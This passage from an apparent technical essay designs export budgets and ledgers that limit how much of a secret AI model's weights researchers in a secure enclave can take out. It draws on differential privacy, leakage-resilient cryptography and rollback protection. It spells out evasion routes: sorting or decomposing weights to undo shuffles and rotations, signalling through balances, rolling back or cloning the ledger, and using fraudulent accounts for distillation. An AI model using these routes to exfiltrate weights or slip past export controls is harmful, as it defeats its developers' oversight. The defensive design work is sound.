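The quotas removed nearly all the damage done by the simpler attacker but less than half of that done by the better-informed one, who sent no requests to domains that had used up their quota. The better-informed attacker caused an error of 29.4% with ten domains and did no better with 100. The number of visitors mattered more than the number of domains. The error fell to 10.9% when the attacker controlled the less-visited sites ranked 41st to 50th instead of the top ten.

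Quota size also mattered. In the main attack test, an advertising-site quota of 1 or 2 kept errors close to normal. With a quota of 3, the median error rose to 12.5%, and with 5 it was about 20%, because the attacker's domains could again drain the global budget. Quotas that were too small blocked honest measurements.

These percentages do not apply to an enclave, but its operator should plan for the informed attacker. Browsers drop data silently when a budget runs out, so an attacker has to guess which domains still work, whereas an enclave refuses openly and colleagues can tell each other how much budget they have left. An enclave has no equivalent of the visitor's click, which is hard to obtain in large numbers. The closest substitute is a registered project with an approved plan. The operator can limit how many new accounts a project may open, much as Big Bird limits how many sites one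 click can bring in.

According to Tholoniat and colleagues, the W3C draft now records the limits of separate budgets and uses Big Bird's algorithm to manage the global one. The risk of deliberate exhaustion had been holding up the draft's wider review. An April notice (W3C, 2026) listed a request to add a global budget and quotas for advertising sites as closed. Two of the paper's authors also edit the specification, so the adoption is not an independent judgement, although it went through W3C's public process. The September 2026 version is still a working draft, and W3C notes that publishing it does not imply endorsement.

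### One release for many readers

Separate accounts can also make the ledger overcount. If all 60 researchers request the same 1 GB file and each request reduces the common budget, the charges come to 60 GB, more than twice the lifetime total, even though only 1 GB of information has left the enclave.

DProvDB, a database system that Shufan Zhang and Xi He described in 2023, tracks privacy losses for analysts who may collude. Its table has a row for each analyst and a column for each view, a prepared summary of the data. The administrator can set limits for each row, each column and the whole table. A query has to satisfy every limit, much as an export has to fit within every account in the nested design.

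Suppose ten analysts are each entitled to the same count at ε = 0.5. If the system adds fresh noise for each of them, they can average their answers to cancel part of the noise, and their combined ε can reach 5. DProvDB can instead derive all the answers from a single noisy result. Analysts with the best access receive that result, and the others receive it with more noise added. A noisier copy reveals nothing more about the data to someone who already has the better one, so if analysts collude, their combined privacy loss is the largest individual loss instead of the sum.

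Exact exports don't need noise. The gate charges the common account once for each file, however many approved researchers receive it, much as Chrome counted a saved query only once against its page limits. Later processing that does not use the weights again adds no charge. For example, if a table of 500 accuracies to four decimals has already been exported and charged at 6,644 bits, the figures can be rounded to whole percentages without a further charge.

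In the reverse order, with the whole percentages exported first, the gate can charge the detailed table only for the information it adds. The gate charges 3,329 bits for the whole percentages. Each four-decimal figure can then take at most 100 values consistent with its rounded version, which adds 6.64 bits per figure, or about 3,322 bits for all 500. The two exports total 6,651 bits, almost the same as the detailed table alone, whereas charging for both in full would total 9,973 bits. To apply the lower charge safely, the gate must keep the earlier table and reject any new figure that does not match it.

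The personal charge for a shared file can stay with the researcher who first requested it, or later users can take over part of it. Splitting the charge gives researchers a reason to look for an existing file before requesting a new one, and to choose exports that colleagues can use. A public catalogue of released files would help them find existing ones.

### False accounts

The personal and institutional caps all assume that the operator knows who is behind each account, but commercial AI services often don't know this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to train rival models on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

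These are the company's own figures about competitors, and it has not published the underlying records with them. It says it identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from industry partners.

The average was about 670 exchanges per account. If use was spread evenly, a cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have blocked any of them. If it was uneven, the operators could have moved traffic from busy accounts to quiet ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing exposed some groups of accounts, but such signs tend to appear only after much of the data has left.

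B4B, a defence that Jan Dubiński and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to make false accounts less useful without identifying them. It is meant for services that turn customers' images into lists of numbers, which a thief could use to train a copy of the service's model. B4B estimates how much of the space of possible outputs each customer has explored and adds more noise as that share grows. A thief could keep each account's share low by spreading the queries over several accounts, so B4B also transforms the numbers differently for each account. The thief then has to work out how to align the numbers from different accounts before combining them, and loses accuracy in doing so.

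An enclave could not easily borrow either method. Research may legitimately require a broad range of outputs, and extra noise would spoil the most thorough studies. Transforming outputs differently for each person would stop honest researchers from comparing their findings. If the operator gave researchers the key to undo the transformations, any thieves among them would have it too.

But the operator of an enclave can check its users more thoroughly than a commercial service can, because it admits only 60 people. It can confirm each person's identity with their employer, ask for a passport, meet them in person and make them sign an agreement. Inventing a researcher is harder than setting up a false customer account, which may take minutes, because it requires a plausible career and people willing to vouch for it. Exclusion is also a serious penalty for a real scientist, much more so than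 losing one account is for a reseller with 20,000.

By itself, a stated research purpose or a university email address is weak evidence that an applicant is a genuine researcher. Anthropic found that educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes were among the most commonly exploited routes for setting up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened its checks on all of them. The operator should check the person, the institution and the link between them, and repeat the check when somebody changes jobs.

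A genuine researcher who passes vetting could still lend an account to someone else, and an intruder could steal a password or hide data in an honest researcher's files.

Under the common cap, these accounts cannot take out more than 25 GB in total, even if one party controls all 60. Mistakes in vetting then mainly hurt the other researchers, because an impostor can use up their share of the budget. Under the nested caps, a party that controls all five accounts at one institution can take at most 4 GB. A well-funded state might place people at seven institutions and use up the whole budget, which would end the research early. If the estimate of 250 GB for the smallest useful copy is right, the state would still be 225 GB short.

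## When a budget may reset

The shared limit of 25 GB protects the weights only if nobody resets it, because exported data does not expire. If the operator reset it every year, ten allowances would add up to 250 GB, the assumed size of a whole useful copy, and the tenth would become available nine years after the first. If better compression halved the smallest useful copy to 125 GB in the meantime, five allowances would be enough, and the fifth would become available after four years.

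A budget that refills while the weights stay the same is a rate limit. Researchers will still ask for refills, because their work stops when a lifetime total runs out.

### Windows and refills

Suppose the operator grants the whole group 1 GB a month, slightly less than the average of 1.04 GB in the running example. If the budget follows calendar months, the count resets to zero on the first of each month. Researchers can then export 1 GB on 31 January and another on 1 February, so two months' allowance leaves the enclave in two days.

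A rolling window closes this gap. Before each release, the gate adds up everything that left in the past 30 days and checks that the new file still fits within the budget. Chrome's Select URL feature did this with a 24-hour window. The gate has to store the date and size of every export in the window, and a group that uses its whole 1 GB budget at once can't export anything more for 30 days.

With gradual refill, the balance grows by about 33 MB a day, and the ledger has to store only the current balance and the time of the last update. The operator should cap the balance, for instance at 1 GB. Without a cap, unused allowance accumulates, and 12 GB can leave in one afternoon after a year with no transfers.

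| Rule for the whole group | Most that can leave in two days | Most that can leave in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per calendar month | 2 GB | 120 GB |
| 1 GB in any 30 days | 1 GB | 122 GB |
| Gradual refill, balance capped at 1 GB | 1.1 GB | 123 GB |
| Gradual refill, no cap on the balance | Everything saved so far | 123 GB |
| 25 GB in total, no refill | 25 GB | 25 GB |

The choice of window greatly affects how much can leave over two days, but hardly affects the total over ten years. Only the last rule limits the long-run total, but it lets all 25 GB leave at once, so it also needs a rate cap.

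An operator can also make the lifetime total available in portions, for example 1.04 GB a month for 24 months, with no more added after that. This looks like a monthly refill to the researchers, but the total is fixed in advance. Researchers can still use any of the 25 GB left after 24 months.

### Apple's daily budgets

The best-documented case of a refilling budget comes from Apple. In 2016 it announced that its devices would use local differential privacy, in which each device adds random noise to data, such as an emoji its owner typed, before sending it to Apple. Apple did not publish how much noise the devices added. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked this out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* by experimenting with the software and reverse-engineering its code.

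They found that ε was 1 or 2 for each piece of data, which researchers would consider reasonable. But the software kept a separate balance for each type of data and topped it up every day. The settings allowed two new words a day at ε = 2 each, and ten links into apps, one search lookup and one emoji at ε = 1 each, for a total of 16 a day. The links did not yet work on Macs, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day, or 2,190 a year. On iPhones, where an older setting allowed only one new word, it was 14 a day.

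The balance had no cap, as in the fourth row of the table. Tang and colleagues describe someone who types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. Ten of the 20 reports leave that day and ten the next, so the loss over two days is 20, although the allowance is 1 a day. The refill rate could also change without notice. In a test version of the next iPhone operating system, Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29. Twice in six months they saw a balance jump upwards, which they could not explain.

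Wired reported Apple's reply that people had to opt in. Apple also disputed how far it could link data to a particular person, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple’s ‘Differential Privacy’ Still Collects Too Much Specific Data*. The second defence is reasonable, because repeated reports are much harder to exploit if nobody can tell which ones came from the same device. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* states that the reports carry no identifier and that Apple does not store network addresses. Tang and colleagues left open how much separating reports from devices in this way helps.

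Repetition does damage if someone can link the reports. In 2022 researchers at Imperial College London described an attack on Apple's scheme that combines several noisy reports from one user and could reveal the user's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings, according to Brogan in *Privacy gaps in Apple’s data collection scheme revealed*. A thief in an enclave can easily link exports, since the thief decides what goes into each one and can number the pieces.

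Apple's later documents still describe daily limits. The edition of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* that was online in February 2022 allows one emoji report a day at ε = 4, for a total ε of 1,460 a year, and two reports a day at ε = 4 on websites that play media automatically. A later edition raises the ε for the website reports to 8. The 2022 edition gives no lifetime limit, but it promises that Apple keeps the data for at most 18 months. For users who trust that promise, refilling the budget makes some sense, because old reports are deleted as new ones arrive. An enclave operator can't justify a refill this way, because a thief makes no promise to delete what was taken.

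In April 2025, Apple described using differential privacy to learn which emoji people ask its AI to draw, and said it would extend the method to other AI features. It gave no ε or daily limit. Apple's earlier article *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains that the guarantee for a Photos feature covers one set of counts, and lists accounting across several sets as a next step. So Apple has published limits per report, per day and per set of counts, but these documents give no limit on what a device may reveal over its lifetime.

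### New budget for new data

A budget can safely refill if the new allowance applies only to a new secret. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built on this principle for companies that keep training models on a growing stream of personal data. Sage divides the stream into blocks, such as one for each day. Whenever the company releases a model, Sage counts the privacy loss against the budgets of the blocks used to train it. A block that uses up its budget is retired for good, while each new block starts with a full one.

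Suppose the ceiling for each block of data is ε = 1 and each model trained on it uses ε = 0.1. If the company trains a model every third day on the latest 30 days of data, each block goes into ten models and reaches the ceiling just as it leaves the 30-day window, so training can continue indefinitely. If the company trains a model every day, each block reaches the ceiling after ten days, so each model can use only the latest ten days of data.

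The browser measurements that Tholoniat and colleagues studied follow the same pattern, with a separate budget for each week's records. In both systems, the budget belongs to the data, so a new advertiser or a new model does not restore it.

But new data can contain an old secret. Lécuyer and colleagues mostly consider a guarantee that protects single events. In one of their examples, which predicts the length of taxi rides in New York, it would protect each ride. If a commuter takes the same taxi every morning, each day's block records the same habit but gets a full new budget. Lécuyer and colleagues acknowledge that protecting everything about a person would be a stronger guarantee, but one much harder to sustain on a stream.

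By this standard, a finished model is one block that never grows, so its budget should never refill. A successor model is a new block only if its weights are really new.

### Projects, people and contracts

A new project is probably the most common reason for requesting a new budget, and the weakest. The new project uses the same weights as the old one, so its exports can be combined with the earlier ones. If each project gets 25 GB, ten projects could together export the whole 250 GB copy.

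An early system in Google's Chrome browser had a similar weakness even though its budgets were permanent. Chrome reported noisy statistics about browsing and, according to Access Now's *Differential privacy, part 3*, limited ε to 4.39 or 7.78 for repeated reports of the same value. But it kept a separate budget for each of 135 statistics, some of which were closely related. When a website offered an Android user its app, Chrome reported the site's address once for showing the offer and again if the user dismissed it. Both reports revealed that the person had visited the site, but they drew on different budgets. An enclave that opens a budget for each research question would have the same weakness, because a researcher can always reword the question slightly.

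A new researcher is no ground for a reset either, because the weights do not become harder to reconstruct when another person arrives.

A budget should not reset when a contract ends, though the case for a reset is more plausible here because the contract may require the researcher to delete everything. A reset would be safe if every copy were gone, but the operator cannot check this. A thief would sign a declaration of deletion and keep the files, and an honest researcher may have forgotten a backup or already published the data. Deletion clauses are still useful because they leave fewer copies for others to steal.

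### Retired models and successors

After a developer retires a model and stops offering it to users, its weights may remain better than anything free to download for a long time. Old exports still matter as long as the weights are worth stealing. Once the weights are no longer worth stealing, the model needs no budget, and the operator can let researchers export what they like, unless a successor contains much of the retired model. In that case, the old weights still reveal part of a current secret.

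Publishing the old weights can make this worse. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further for a new purpose) and the changes compress to 20 GB. While both versions are secret, a thief needs about 250 GB to get either one. Once the developer publishes the old version, a thief can rebuild the new one from 20 GB. With a safety factor of ten, the total allowed out over the new version's lifetime falls from 25 GB to 2 GB.

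The case for a new budget is strongest when the developer has trained a new model from scratch. Its weights started from different random numbers, so a piece of the old weight file should not fit into the new one. But the developer must also remove the old weights from the enclave, or at least make them unreadable to everyone who exports under the new budget. Researchers can encode anything they can read into an export, so if both models stay in the enclave, they can use the new model's 25 GB budget to export 25 GB of the old one.

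If researchers can read an old model and a new one together, as they often want to when comparing a model with its predecessor, they can use the new model's budget to export the old model. Suppose the operator adds a model every year, gives each one 25 GB and keeps them all. By the start of the tenth year, researchers could have exported 250 GB of the first model. That model may be worthless by then, but they could instead have exported 100 GB of the seventh, which is only three years old. To prevent this, the gate can count each export in full against the budget of every model that the researcher's program was able to read. A program that compares two models then draws on both budgets, and a program that can open only the new model draws only on the new budget.

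Many successors lie between a fresh start and a light revision. Suppose the old weights are gone from the enclave, *E* is the amount already exported from the old model, and *C* is the full size of the weights that the successor takes over. The earlier exports can hold at most *E* bits about those weights, and there are only *C* bits to know. So the operator should start the successor's account with

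*L* − min(*E*, *C*)

The table applies this to a successor of the same size, with a lifetime total of 25 GB, after researchers have exported the full 25 GB from the old model. In the second row, the developer reuses only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into its first 16,000 numbers. For 200,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, the matrix is 6.4 GB.

| What the successor takes over | Size of the shared weights | Old exports that carry over | Budget for the successor |
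|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 GB | 0 GB | 25 GB |
| The table of tokens | 6.4 GB | 6.4 GB | 18.6 GB |
| A tenth of the layers | 200 GB | 25 GB | 0 GB |
| Everything, with light fine-tuning | 2,000 GB | 25 GB | 0 GB |

A model gets no new budget even when nine tenths of its weights are new. The earlier exports may all have come from the tenth of the layers that survived, and the operator cannot tell which layers a thief chose. Restoring nine tenths of the budget may seem fairer, but it would not allow for this worst case.

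Fine-tuning often makes only small changes to a model's weights, although it can change every one of them, and a simple comparison might then show no match between the two versions. Much of the difference may disappear when a thief rounds both versions to 2 bits per weight. The thief could then take a different tenth of the model from each of ten versions and combine the pieces into a working copy.

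The operator can test how much a successor model differs from the old one by compressing it twice, once on its own and once using the old model as a reference. If the smallest useful copy is about 250 GB both times, the old weights reveal little about the new ones. If the reference shrinks it to 20 GB, the two models are essentially one secret and should share one budget. A developer that sometimes fine-tunes and sometimes retrains would have to run this test for every release.

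### Refreshing a key

Cryptographers have found a way to reset a leakage budget without replacing everything that depends on the secret. The bounded-retrieval model sets a lifetime limit on leakage and assumes that the key stays the same. In 2010 two groups introduced an alternative, which Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues call continual memory leakage in *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*. The owner replaces the key at regular intervals, and an attacker may learn a limited number of bits about the key in each period, with no limit on the total.

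The method depends on having many different secret keys that do the same job. Imagine a lock that opens for any two numbers that add up to 100. The owner's key is 37 and 63 this month, and next month the owner refreshes it to 82 and 18. A thief who learned the 37 in the first month and the 18 in the second has two numbers that add up to 55, and the lock stays shut. The lock itself has not changed, so nobody else needs to know about the refresh. (Anyone could work out a key to this lock. Real schemes use a condition that is easy to check and very hard to satisfy without already holding a key.)

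Brakerski and colleagues built encryption schemes of this kind. One stays secure even if just under half of its secret memory leaks in every period. Another, which relies on a less standard assumption, stays secure even if nearly all of it leaks. In both schemes, the owner must erase each old key completely, because otherwise an attacker could copy the first key a little at a time.

In *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues did the same for signatures and for proving identity. The counting argument behind an export budget fails here, because the total leak can be many times longer than the key. Their proof instead uses two kinds of key, good and bad. Both kinds work, and an attacker who sees only a limited leak cannot tell which is in use. They replace the good keys with bad ones, one period at a time, without the attacker noticing. By the end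 the attacker has seen only bad keys, and producing a good key from those would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The guarantee depends on that belief being correct, whereas an export budget holds against any amount of computing power.

Even these schemes cannot survive the loss of one whole key within a single period.

### Reordering and rotating the weights

A trained network can be stored as many different weight files that compute exactly the same answers, which looks promising for this purpose. Each layer is made of units, and each unit has weights for its inputs and for its outputs. If the operator swaps two units within a layer, along with all their weights, the file changes but the model's answers do not. The operator could shuffle the units within each layer every month, erase the old file, and hope that a fragment from January no longer fits one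 from February.

The shuffle fails because a thief can undo it inside the enclave. Suppose three units have first incoming weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and next month's file lists the same units as 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. A thief who sorts them from smallest to largest before copying anything gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in both months. The sorted file is the same every month, so the fragments fit together as though the operator had never shuffled the units. If two units have equal first weights, the thief can compare their second weights.

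The toy lock has the same weakness, because a thief could turn every valid key into the standard key, 50 and 50, and copy that key one digit per month. A real continual-leakage scheme can be secure only if no fast program turns all the refreshed keys into one standard key, since a thief could leak that key bit by bit. A program that sorts a network's units is a fast program of this kind.

Rotation is a stronger disguise than shuffling, because it mixes the units with one another. Where a model multiplies its internal numbers by one matrix *A* and then directly by another matrix *B*, the operator can insert a random rotation *R* and cancel it again:

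*B* × *A* = (*B* × *R*⁻¹) × (*R* × *A*)

The two stored matrices are now different, but their product is the same. The thief can multiply them, which removes *R*, and then split the product using the singular value decomposition, a standard method that lists the directions in a matrix from strongest to weakest. With a fixed rule for the signs, it gives the same two factors every month, apart from rounding errors, which a model usually tolerates.

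Even if a model had no convenient standard form, the thief could export the order of the units after each shuffle. The order of 64,000 units takes up about 116 KB, which comes to 35 MB for 300 such layers and about 840 MB for 24 monthly shuffles. The thief could export all the orders, realign the fragments outside, and still have more than 24 GB of the budget left for weights. Adding a little fresh noise to the weights at each shuffle would not help much either, because if the noise is small enough for the model to keep working, a copy assembled from several noisy versions will probably work too.

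A theorem in *Storing Secrets on Continually Leaky Devices* (Dodis, Lewko and colleagues, 2011) supports the same conclusion. If a secret of *s* bits is refreshed by any random procedure, an attacker with unlimited computing power can learn one bit between refreshes and, after only *s* bits, hold a complete version of the secret that the refreshes could have produced. At each step, the attacker's program lists all the versions that the current one could still turn into, picks the first in an order fixed beforehand, and leaks the next bit of that version. The list can shrink with each refresh, but it cannot shrink sharply very often, so an attacker who starts at a random time will probably pick the same version at every step.

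For a cryptographic key, making such a list would take far too long, so Dodis and colleagues could still build a secure scheme, which splits a secret between two devices that leak separately. They note that one leaky device cannot hide a value that anyone can easily read from it, because the first leaked bit may be the value's first bit. An enclave where researchers can open the whole file has the same problem. None of these cryptography papers discusses model weights, so applying their reasoning to shuffled networks is an inference, but the sorting attack does not depend on the theorem.

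The operator could let researchers run only a fixed menu of analyses, which would stop them from sorting the units. But it would also block the research that needs an enclave, because people who study a model's internal workings have to write their own programs.

Retraining the model from a new random start is closer to refreshing a key. The new model would do the same job with different weights, and the operator would have to erase the old ones, as Brakerski and colleagues require for old keys. The operator should also check that the two sets of weights do not become similar once their units are sorted. A second training run would cost about as much as the first, which is far too much to spend on another 25 GB of exports. But a developer that is training a new model from scratch anyway can move the researchers to it, remove the old weights from the enclave and open a new account.

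## Running the ledger

Once an account is open, every export from the invented enclave goes through the gate in the same order:

1. The gate copies the file to storage that the researcher cannot change.
2. It computes the charge from that copy.
3. It reserves the charge in the accounts of the researcher, the project, the institution and the whole group.
4. A reviewer looks at the file.
5. The gate turns the reservation into a charge and releases the file.
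6. It records that the file has left.

A researcher who could edit the file after the review could replace an approved chart with a slice of the weights. To prevent this, the gate takes a fingerprint of its copy, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and checks it again before release. Budget for the file is reserved before the review because a review can take days, and other researchers could use up what remains in the meantime. Abandoned reservations would keep budget from being used, so each should expire, perhaps after ten working days.

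The gate has to deduct each export from the budget before sending the file. If it sent the file first and crashed before recording the deduction, the export would go uncounted, and a thief who could make the gate crash could repeat this with every file. If it deducts first and crashes before sending, the ledger shows less budget than actually remains, which is the safer mistake.

### Two sessions at once

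Suppose the common account has 1,000 MB left, and two researchers at different institutions request 600 MB and 700 MB within the same second. If the gate checks the balance in one step and deducts in another, this can happen:

| Step | Session A (600 MB) | Session B (700 MB) | Balance in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 1,000 MB, enough | | 1,000 MB |
| 2 | | Reads 1,000 MB, enough | 1,000 MB |
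| 3 | Writes 400 MB and sends the file | | 400 MB |
| 4 | | Writes 300 MB and sends the file | 300 MB |

The two researchers have exported 1,300 MB, which is 300 MB too much, but the ledger shows 300 MB still available. The error could be much larger if all 60 researchers requested their first 1 GB at the same moment, because every check could show the full 25 GB available and 60 GB could leave the enclave.

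The gate avoids this by checking and deducting in a single step that no other request can interrupt (an atomic transaction). It handles session A first, leaving 400 MB, and then refuses session B. The same step covers all four accounts, as in the browser system that Tholoniat and colleagues designed. An enclave that releases at most 60 files a day can do this by putting all requests in one queue, without the elaborate software banks need to do it quickly.

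### Refunds

The gate can return a reservation to all four accounts if the file never left the enclave, for example because the researcher withdrew it or the reviewer rejected it. It should never do this for a released export, even one that a reviewer approved by mistake, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

Failed transfers are harder to classify. Google's Aggregation Service, which added up encrypted browser reports for advertisers, allowed each report to count towards only one summary. Google's *Diagnose your Aggregation Jobs* warns that the service sometimes failed to write a finished summary but still used up the reports' budget, so the advertiser could not run the job again.

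Advertising companies could ask Google to restore the budget. *Aggregate Report Accounting Budget Recovery Criteria & Process* (Eke, 2024) limited each company to two requests a week, though one request could cover several jobs. Google would restore the budget for a group of reports only once. Neither limit applied if Google's own systems had caused the failure. Eke acknowledged that a dishonest company could claim a failure for every job, process all its reports twice and perhaps learn about particular people. Google planned to suspend recovery for companies that asked too often and was considering a public ledger of recoveries and the reasons for them.

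An enclave can avoid most appeals over failed transfers by sending the same file again. The gate keeps its own copy and can check that the fingerprints match, so the second attempt reveals nothing new except its timing. The ledger still counts the first transfer in full, even if it broke off early, because the gate may have no record of how much arrived.

### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can give away a secret, even though nothing leaves, if the reason for refusing depends on the secret. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives the example of a database that must not reveal any single number. A user asks for the sum of three numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the database refuses. The largest number must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, the answer would not determine any of the three numbers, so the database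 would have answered. The user can conclude that all three are 5.

A refusal can also reveal more once a later query is answered. In Shmatikov's second example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the database must not reveal any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

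In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The program decides whether to refuse using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given, without looking at the data. Anyone who knows those questions and answers could make the same decision, so they learn nothing from a refusal. In the first example, the program would refuse to give the largest number after every sum, because for any sum, there is some possible set of numbers that the answer would expose. The disadvantage is that the program refuses many questions that would have been harmless to answer.

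Researchers in the enclave can already read the weights, so a refusal doesn't reveal anything new to them. The risk is that an accomplice outside notices that an expected file is missing. For the table of 500 accuracies, the charge is always 6,644 bits. Anyone with a copy of the ledger could predict whether it fits, so a refusal for lack of budget reveals nothing about the weights. (The researcher's decision to request the table might, but that is a separate message.)

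The size of a compressed file, by contrast, can depend on the weights. Suppose 10 MB are left, and the file would compress to 9 MB for some weights and 11 MB for others. If the file doesn't appear outside, the accomplice learns something about the weights. A reviewer who rejects a file because it looks like a piece of the weights file creates the same problem.

The operator has to deduct bits for a refusal if it depends on the secret and anyone outside can detect it. With one release per researcher at noon each day, an accomplice sees only whether a file arrives, and the bit per day that the operator deducted at the start covers that. If the gate also sent out a notice with one of eight reasons, the operator would have to deduct another three bits for each notice. Reasons that stay inside the enclave can be as detailed as the researcher needs.

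### Chrome's Privacy Budget

Before Google built the bit limits for Select URL, it proposed a more ambitious ledger for Chrome, called the Privacy Budget. It was meant to stop fingerprinting, in which a website recognises a browser by its combination of screen size, fonts, language and other features. The browser would estimate how many bits each feature revealed and add up the bits each site had read. Google suggested that once a site went over its limit, the browser could return an error, give a noisy or generic answer, or stop the site from storing and sending data. According to Google's page on the proposal, no browser had implemented it.

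Brave, whose browser uses the same underlying code as Chrome, criticised the privacy budget idea in 2019. *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021), a longer analysis from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, argued that nobody could measure the bits properly. Counting the same average number of bits for every site that reads a feature overstates what common values reveal and understates what rare ones reveal. Counting the bits for the actual value requires the browser to know how common each value is, and makes the count unpredictable. Adding up the bits from separate features also counts some information twice, because some features are related, such as a screen's width and height.

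The budget would also have been very small. Rescorla thought a site could safely learn at most about 24 bits, since that leaves each of some 4 billion users in a group of 256 on average. But a browser sends some information with every request, and all of it has to count against the budget because the site could be using it. The estimates Rescorla lists for a single request from Firefox add up to nearly 26 bits. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a site could still have used much of its budget before asking for anything.

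An enclave avoids the measurement problem by counting permitted values against the budget, but two other objections apply to it more directly. Rescorla warned that websites would break unpredictably, because whichever script loaded first could use up the budget and leave a later one, such as a video call, without the information it needed. Mozilla's *Analysis of Google's Privacy Budget Proposal* adds that the loading order depends on network speed, so a site could work for one visitor and fail for another. In an enclave, a careless early export could prevent a project from releasing its main results. A project can avoid this by reserving budget for its essential tables before exporting anything else.

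The budget could also be used for tracking. Suppose a browser has 40 features worth one bit each and a budget of 20 bits. On a first visit, a tracking company reads 20 features chosen at random, which exhausts the budget. On later visits, only those 20 still work. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 features from 40, so the pattern can carry 37 bits, more than enough to single out one person.

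If the operator published everyone's balances outside the enclave, a dishonest researcher could leak data through them by reserving a chosen number of bytes, waiting for the new balance to appear, and then cancelling. With a balance of 1 GB, each published figure could carry about 30 bits. The operator can safely publish the charges for files that have left if outsiders could already work them out from the files, but reservations and cancelled requests should stay inside.

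### When the budget runs out

The simplest response to a request that exceeds an account's remaining budget is an error that identifies the account and the shortfall. Google's Aggregation Service returned such an error, along with a file listing the reports responsible. An enclave can do the same, as long as the message stays inside it.

If the remaining budget doesn't cover 500 accuracies to four decimals, the gate could also offer them as whole percentages, which need half as many bits. Coarser results still count against the budget, because they still reveal something. Rescorla notes that rounding a screen's width to multiples of 1,024 pixels still distinguishes a phone from a large display. The researcher should decide whether to accept rounded figures, because someone might publish them as exact if the gate rounded them without saying so.

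Waiting helps only if more budget could become available, for instance if the operator releases the total in monthly portions or someone else's reservation might expire. It doesn't help once the researchers have used up the lifetime total.

On appeal, the operator can move unused allowance from one account to another, but it should not be able to add to the common account. Ten successful appeals for 2.5 GB each would double the lifetime total, even if each looked reasonable to the people deciding it.

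### Restoring an old ledger

None of these rules help if somebody can replace the ledger with an older copy. Suppose the group has exported 20 GB, and an intruder with administrator rights restores the ledger from the first day. The balance returns to 25 GB, so total exports can reach 45 GB. If the intruder restores the ledger only when the budget is empty, nine restorations are enough to export all 250 GB of the weights.

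Encryption does not prevent this. Intel's SGX, a feature of some processors, isolates a program from the rest of its computer and lets it encrypt its files so that no other program can read or change them. (Intel also calls such a program an enclave, but it is much smaller than a research enclave.) An old encrypted file is as genuine as the latest one, and the processor does not record which is the latest. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank account that holds 300. Payments of 100 and 200 empty it, but an attacker can restart the program with the old file that shows a balance of 300 and spend the money again.

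The usual protection against someone restoring an old copy of the ledger is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. The program raises it whenever the ledger changes and stores the new value in the ledger file. When the program restarts, it accepts the file only if the stored value matches the counter. Matetic and colleagues found that SGX's own counters took 80 to 250 milliseconds to raise and wore out after about 1.05 million writes. At four updates a second, a counter would last about three days.

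Those limits matter much less for research exports. If each of the 60 researchers exports a file every day and each file needs three updates, the ledger changes 131,400 times in 24 months, an eighth of the counter's life. A quarter-second delay makes no difference to a file that leaves at noon. The greater weakness is that reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing a battery from the computer could delete all the counters. A gate that finds no counter should therefore stop all exports instead of restarting from zero.

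ROTE stores the counters on several computers, which check one another. To tolerate *f* compromised computers and *u* that are unreachable or restarting, it needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

computers. With one of each, that makes four. Three of them must confirm every update, and three must answer when the ledger restarts. Any two groups of three out of four have at least two computers in common. At most one of those is compromised, so at least one honest computer has the latest count. An update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, and hundreds of milliseconds or more between distant regions. According to Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can defeat the system only by resetting every participating computer to its initial state. Nimble, a system from 2023, provides rollback protection for programs that run in the cloud.

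The researchers can also help detect a rollback. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) had the users of a protected program check its history together, and the program still ran at 72% to 98% of its normal speed. In an enclave, each researcher could keep a receipt for their latest export and report it if that export disappeared from the ledger. This would not stop the first extra files from leaving, and a researcher who was stealing files would be unlikely to report a missing entry.

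An operator may need to restore an old copy of the ledger for an honest reason, such as a failed disk. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes Rebound, a system that permits authorised restorations, keeps them open to audit and blocks all others. But even an authorised restoration makes budget that was already spent look available again, so the operator has to add every release since the backup to the restored ledger. If no record of those releases survives, the operator should assume that the line ran at full capacity. If the line is limited to 1 GB a day and the backup is three days old, that means deducting 3 GB from the remaining budget.

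### Several enclaves, one total

An intruder without an old file may still be able to start a second copy of the ledger program from the current file. This creates two ledgers, each with the whole remaining balance. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 published designs that rely on SGX and found that about a fifth were vulnerable to this kind of cloning, including some that use monotonic counters and are safe against rollback.

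An operator can make the same mistake without an intruder, by holding the weights at two sites and giving each its own ledger with a 25 GB limit. Researchers could then export 50 GB in total and combine it. Exchanging records every night doesn't solve this, because both sites could use the same remaining allowance during the day.

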